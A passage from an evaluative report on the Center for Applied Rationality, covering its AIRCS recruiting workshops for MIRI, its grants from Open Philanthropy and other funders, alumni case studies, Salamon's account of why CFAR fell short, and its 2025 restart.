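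A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris told Milchior that MIRI would not take his application further. Milchior concluded that AIRCS had been a job interview, whatever the staff called it. In a public reply, Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had decided the outcome. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but thought he was a strong programmer and worth taking a chance on. Shlegeris agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He said he tried to be open with applicants and believed he did warn them about it. Milchior answered that he didn't recall being told of Shlegeris's guess about his fit and would have found it useful, but admitted that he hadn't asked.

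Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI and that she hoped participants would go on to many different careers in AI safety. She said Milchior's discomfort made sense to her and that the organizers were slowly adjusting the format in response to feedback. She and Shlegeris disputed his report that she had given participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it. Salamon described avoiding such discussions as her own usual practice.

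Milchior accepted that he had misremembered some details and stressed that he was glad to have gone, but Shlegeris confirmed the facts behind his central complaint. It is less clear how common the problem was. Most participants were probably not in the middle of a job application, and one commenter familiar with such events thought they affected Milchior more than most people. But MIRI reported in 2019 that it typically drew its hires and job trials from AIRCS, so other participants must have had similar reasons to be careful about what they said.

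## How funders, participants and CFAR's staff judged the work

No known evaluation covers CFAR for ML on its own. Funders assessed CFAR as a whole, while participants and staff mostly wrote about its ordinary workshops and the programs it ran with MIRI. Nearly all of these evaluators had ties to CFAR, and the funders cared more about whether CFAR brought people into AI safety than about whether those people reasoned better.

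### Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant

In 2016, before CFAR for ML took place, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR over two years, more than nine times FLI's award. It was mainly interested in the workshops because they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It also thought CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people into work on AI risk. It did not list better reasoning among participants as a reason for the grant.

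The evidence was three cases that Open Philanthropy found plausible. Conversations with CFAR and comments by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, suggested that the workshops had played a significant part in FLI's founding. The first MIRI Summer Fellows program seemed to have found researchers for MIRI. The founder of Wave, a startup that cuts the fees on money sent abroad, called CFAR influential in the company's success. After deciding on the grant but before publishing its reasons, Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI. This somewhat weakened the second case, because it left Open Philanthropy with a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of finding researchers for MIRI, though it was still quite unsure.

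Open Philanthropy considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected, and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It published this criticism after CFAR's staff had read the text. CFAR therefore planned to spend $720,000, about 70% of the grant, on organizational improvements such as higher salaries, operations staff and outside accountants. Another $120,000 was for a European version of SPARC.

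Open Philanthropy also feared that CFAR would mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning, whereas it wanted more people with that experience to work on AI risk. This doubt bears directly on the FLI grant, because CFAR for ML was a chance to reach the people Open Philanthropy wanted.

### CFAR's case studies

CFAR's supporters also disagreed about what it had achieved. In the debate over its change of mission in late 2016, the lawyer who had attended an early camp said the community's ideas could help awkward young engineers build a social life and become 10% to 20% more productive. The lawyer had hoped for much more, including rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians, and felt "very disappointed". A defender answered that CFAR's alumni had helped create FLI, whose conference had led to Musk's $10 million.

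CFAR (2017) made the same argument at length in case studies of alumni who worked on existential risk, comparing each person's career with a guess at how it would have gone without CFAR. Several were MIRI researchers. Jessica Taylor, who had planned to work at Google, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to 60%. Scott Garrabrant, whose hiring MIRI had credited to a whole summer of events, said the 2015 Summer Fellows program led him to finish his doctorate in five months. Without it, he would probably have joined MIRI half a year later, or might have taken an academic post instead.

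Some alumni also said that CFAR had improved their research, which is closer to what CFAR had promised FLI. When Taylor was stuck on a problem, she used Focusing to examine why she thought a solution was possible, and this often helped her make progress again. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated that 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output came from its staff becoming more personally effective through CFAR.

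The claim about FLI is larger but depends on a longer chain of events. Four of FLI's five founders were CFAR alumni. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, met people from Boston's rationality community at a 2011 camp. She joined that community when she moved to Boston for her doctorate, and in 2013 she helped start a group house, where she met Tegmark and another future co-founder, Jaan Tallinn. The house later became a hub for FLI's volunteers. Krakovna guessed that without this community FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and that the Puerto Rico conference might not have happened in January 2015.

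If this is right, CFAR helped create the organization that later funded it. There is no evidence that these ties influenced the 2015 award, but they mean that Tegmark's praise of CFAR is not an outsider's opinion.

The case studies are reasonable evidence that CFAR changed some careers, since several people gave specific accounts of when and why they changed their plans. They can't show how often this happened, because CFAR chose alumni who had gone on to relevant work. The estimates are guesses about events that never occurred, and LaVictoire warned that his was probably not well calibrated. The MIRI and FLI stories start with events held between 2011 and 2015, so they provide no evidence about CFAR for ML.

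### The review of the FLI round

Open Philanthropy reviewed the FLI grant round, which it had helped fund, a year and a half after the projects began. Much of the review consists of judgments by Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI administer the round before he joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff read the review before publication.

Open Philanthropy considered the CFAR and SPARC grants together, separately from the other projects. It thought they were "likely to be valuable" for reasons similar to those behind its own grants to the two programs. It reported no attendance, feedback or results for CFAR for ML, although CFAR had probably held the workshop about six months earlier. The omission doesn't suggest that the workshop went badly, because Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations, and had not evaluated them in depth.

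CFAR had asked FLI for money to improve how AI students think, but Open Philanthropy judged CFAR favorably mainly for bringing people into effective altruism and AI safety. A workshop could do this well without improving anyone's reasoning. Open Philanthropy also thought eight other grants, to people and groups in effective altruism, had gone to work that was somewhat likely to happen anyway. It did not say whether CFAR would have held its workshop without FLI's money.

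### Funding from 2018 to 2020

CFAR made enough progress on its organizational problems to keep Open Philanthropy's support, and in January 2018 it received another $1,000,000 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018), CFAR had largely met its milestones for improvement, and Open Philanthropy would judge the new grant mainly by whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs led people to better careers.

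A year later CFAR was short of money. It had skipped its 2018 fundraiser because it believed it had made serious mistakes related to a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and it wanted to investigate before asking for donations. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism, gave it $150,000, the largest grant of that round. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained his reasons for the grant in the fund's write-up, *April 2019* (2019). Habryka also ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, so he was technically a CFAR employee and worked in the same building. He disclosed this and said it made him slightly hesitant to criticize individuals.

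Habryka thought the introductory workshops had done a lot of good by spreading habits of careful discussion such as double crux, making some people who already worked on existential risk much more effective, and drawing others into the field. He was less sure about the future. All of CFAR's founding staff had left except Salamon, who seemed less involved, though he became unsure of that after talking to her. The remaining staff seemed bored by the introductory workshops and more interested in personal productivity than in what he valued most, finding out what is true. He made the grant largely because CFAR might otherwise have had to lay off many of its staff.

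He was more positive about AIRCS, because he thought workshops for programmers could focus almost entirely on forming accurate beliefs. A 2019 review of alignment charities also called AIRCS a "very valuable" way for technically talented researchers to enter the field. The reviewer saw the shortage of such researchers as a major bottleneck. Both judgments were impressions, and neither was based on data about what participants learned.

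The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) list includes a second recommendation of $150,000 for CFAR, which the fund did not pay. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a final $375,000 for general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020), a grant page from the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, describes this as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. The page gives no reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy had said it would judge CFAR on evidence of better careers, but it is unknown whether it found that evidence too weak. Open Philanthropy continued to fund SPARC through CFAR, with $700,000 in 2022.

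Open Philanthropy's three general grants to CFAR came to $2.41 million. Including its grants for SPARC, the total was over $3.5 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page. The page also lists more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FLI's $111,757 was a small part of CFAR's income.

### The charge that CFAR recruited for MIRI

Funders saw recruitment as one of CFAR's strengths, but others thought it compromised the teaching. In an online discussion in October 2021, one commenter estimated that CFAR had become "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but was no longer the case.

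A former staff member said that from 2015 to 2018, most of CFAR's effort, programs and curriculum had nothing to do with finding people for MIRI, though CFAR ran the Summer Fellows program for that purpose and its staff looked out for promising people at ordinary workshops. By the same account, AIRCS began as a fairly independent project that used CFAR's logistical help, then grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. This fits CFAR's estimate that such work made up about half of its workshop output by then. Salamon added that the main reason AIRCS did not return after the pandemic was that MIRI had ended the research programs it was hiring for.

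CFAR's funding was more closely tied to AI risk than its division of effort was. Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that a large majority of donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. CFAR therefore had a financial reason to produce recruits even when most of its classes were about other subjects.

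Salamon has said that CFAR's openness with participants about its AI safety aim varied from year to year. The first camps in 2012 included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official program, but it remained a strong motive for her and influenced whom she wanted to admit and what she wanted to teach. For example, she pushed for classes on Bayesian probability partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. CFAR made the aim explicit again in 2016.

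AIRCS was more open about its purpose. In the comments on Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), someone who had worked on AIRCS said its website described it as a recruitment program for MIRI. About a quarter of the time went to circling, the exercise that had made Milchior uncomfortable. The staff member recalled that it could feel callous to have deep personal conversations with someone for several days and then quickly decide in a staff meeting that they weren't good enough. The staff had discussed this tension and, in this person's view, handled it well, and the person knew of nobody AIRCS had exploited or treated badly.

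Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, disagreed in the same discussion. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without telling them. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but he would still discourage friends and family from attending. Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she had an agenda such as recruiting for AI safety. Sabien gave no specific incidents because he said he wasn't free to share them, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

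The charge that the programs were used for recruiting is therefore largely correct for 2018 to 2020, and the people who ran them accept it. The charge is weaker against the CFAR for ML workshop, which took place earlier and without MIRI, although it also tried to interest participants in alignment as well as train them.

### Salamon's explanation of why CFAR did not achieve more

In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon, who ran CFAR, wrote that it had made less progress than one might have hoped towards a method of reasoning that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. She called her explanation for the lack of progress guesswork, and she had not consulted most of her former colleagues.

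Her central point was that CFAR rarely checked whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. It kept or dropped classes according to whether its staff found them convincing, whether students liked them and seemed changed by them, and whether the staff liked the change. Checking for lasting progress is slow and the results are often disappointing, so instructors drifted towards classes that felt good to teach and to take.

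Salamon had hoped that concern about AI would correct this, since people afraid of a real danger should want methods that work. It didn't, because it takes far too long to find out whether a technique has helped with AI safety. CFAR could see much sooner whether a technique led people to take up careers in the field, admire the instructors or defer to MIRI. Salamon believes these signals influenced what she taught, although she was sincerely trying to help people think rather than persuade them.

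Salamon's main example is *internal double crux*, which adapts double crux for one person whose own views conflict. The person holds a conversation between their abstract beliefs and their gut sense of what will happen until the two agree. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They may accept that a proof is correct and still question themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. She led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real.

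Salamon gave the technique a prominent place in AIRCS and the Summer Fellows program, largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She later suspected that it often let the more articulate side win even when it was wrong. One man had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer very worried about burnout and went back to the work, but he burned out again about a year later. She had several similar stories.

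She also described trying to make AIRCS impressive. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so she wanted participants to judge MIRI by the quality of thinking they saw at the workshop. She avoided asking basic questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about her own views if they might look foolish, or if they went against MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong. Both she and participants such as Milchior were therefore holding back, which would have made an honest discussion even harder.

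This is strong evidence about her motives, because she had little to gain from admitting them. It is weaker evidence about CFAR's effects, since a few bad outcomes can't show how often the technique misled people. Salamon made an exception for CFAR's close work with MIRI's researchers, where CFAR could sometimes see whether a technique helped. Focusing became more respected because it had contributed to concrete research progress.

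Salamon's account casts the most doubt on the third step of the 2015 argument, that training reduces bias. The proposal included no way to tell better reasoning from persuasion, and Salamon thinks she often unintentionally selected for persuasion in the later programs.

### CFAR since 2025

CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022, then no more standard workshops for three years. It held the next one in California in November 2025 (CFAR, *november 2025 workshop pilot program*, 2025) and planned another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. About two-thirds of the material is old. The instructors now all work part-time, and participants pay $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income.

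CFAR has given up the purpose FLI funded it for. Salamon wrote in December 2025 that it no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them of anything about AI policy. She now thinks she used to judge participants too narrowly, by whether they might do good safety work, donate or spread CFAR's culture. She was frightened about AI the whole time and too tired to take an interest in what else they knew.

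She believes the new workshops have solved this problem. Her evidence is that instructors felt more relaxed in November, and that participants gave their highest ratings to an exercise in which they took turns helping each other with whatever they chose. Similar exercises had left many earlier participants feeling hurried or attacked. The evidence is encouraging but limited to the organizers' impressions and exit surveys from one workshop.

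Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom CFAR had presented in 2017 as a researcher it had helped, wrote in 2025 that its programs had often been very helpful to people, including him, but had also "not infrequently" damaged people's thinking. He thought CFAR hadn't done enough to treat newcomers as people who could shape the group's shared story, which encouraged them to defer. Salamon agreed that this was a hard problem and said it was more or less why the restart had taken five years.

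CFAR also advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend. Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 participants in CFAR's longer events. She knew of one more in a person who had signed up but not yet attended. The cases are too few, and the reporting too informal, to tell whether the workshops raise the risk.

The new CFAR is also short of money. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and was seeking another $200,000 to get through 2026. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than return to its old way of raising money. In June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* that another workshop would be held in the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn.

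Recent judgments of CFAR's part in AI safety come mostly from CFAR itself. CFAR (2025) says it played "a significant role" in forming the AI safety community, and Salamon cites the same examples as in 2017, alumni who joined MIRI or helped to found FLI. The case for CFAR's influence is still based mainly on people who attended before the FLI-funded workshop. Outsiders also have little information for judging the teaching. A participant described the November event in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026) partly because there was "surprisingly little information online" about what happens at a CFAR workshop.
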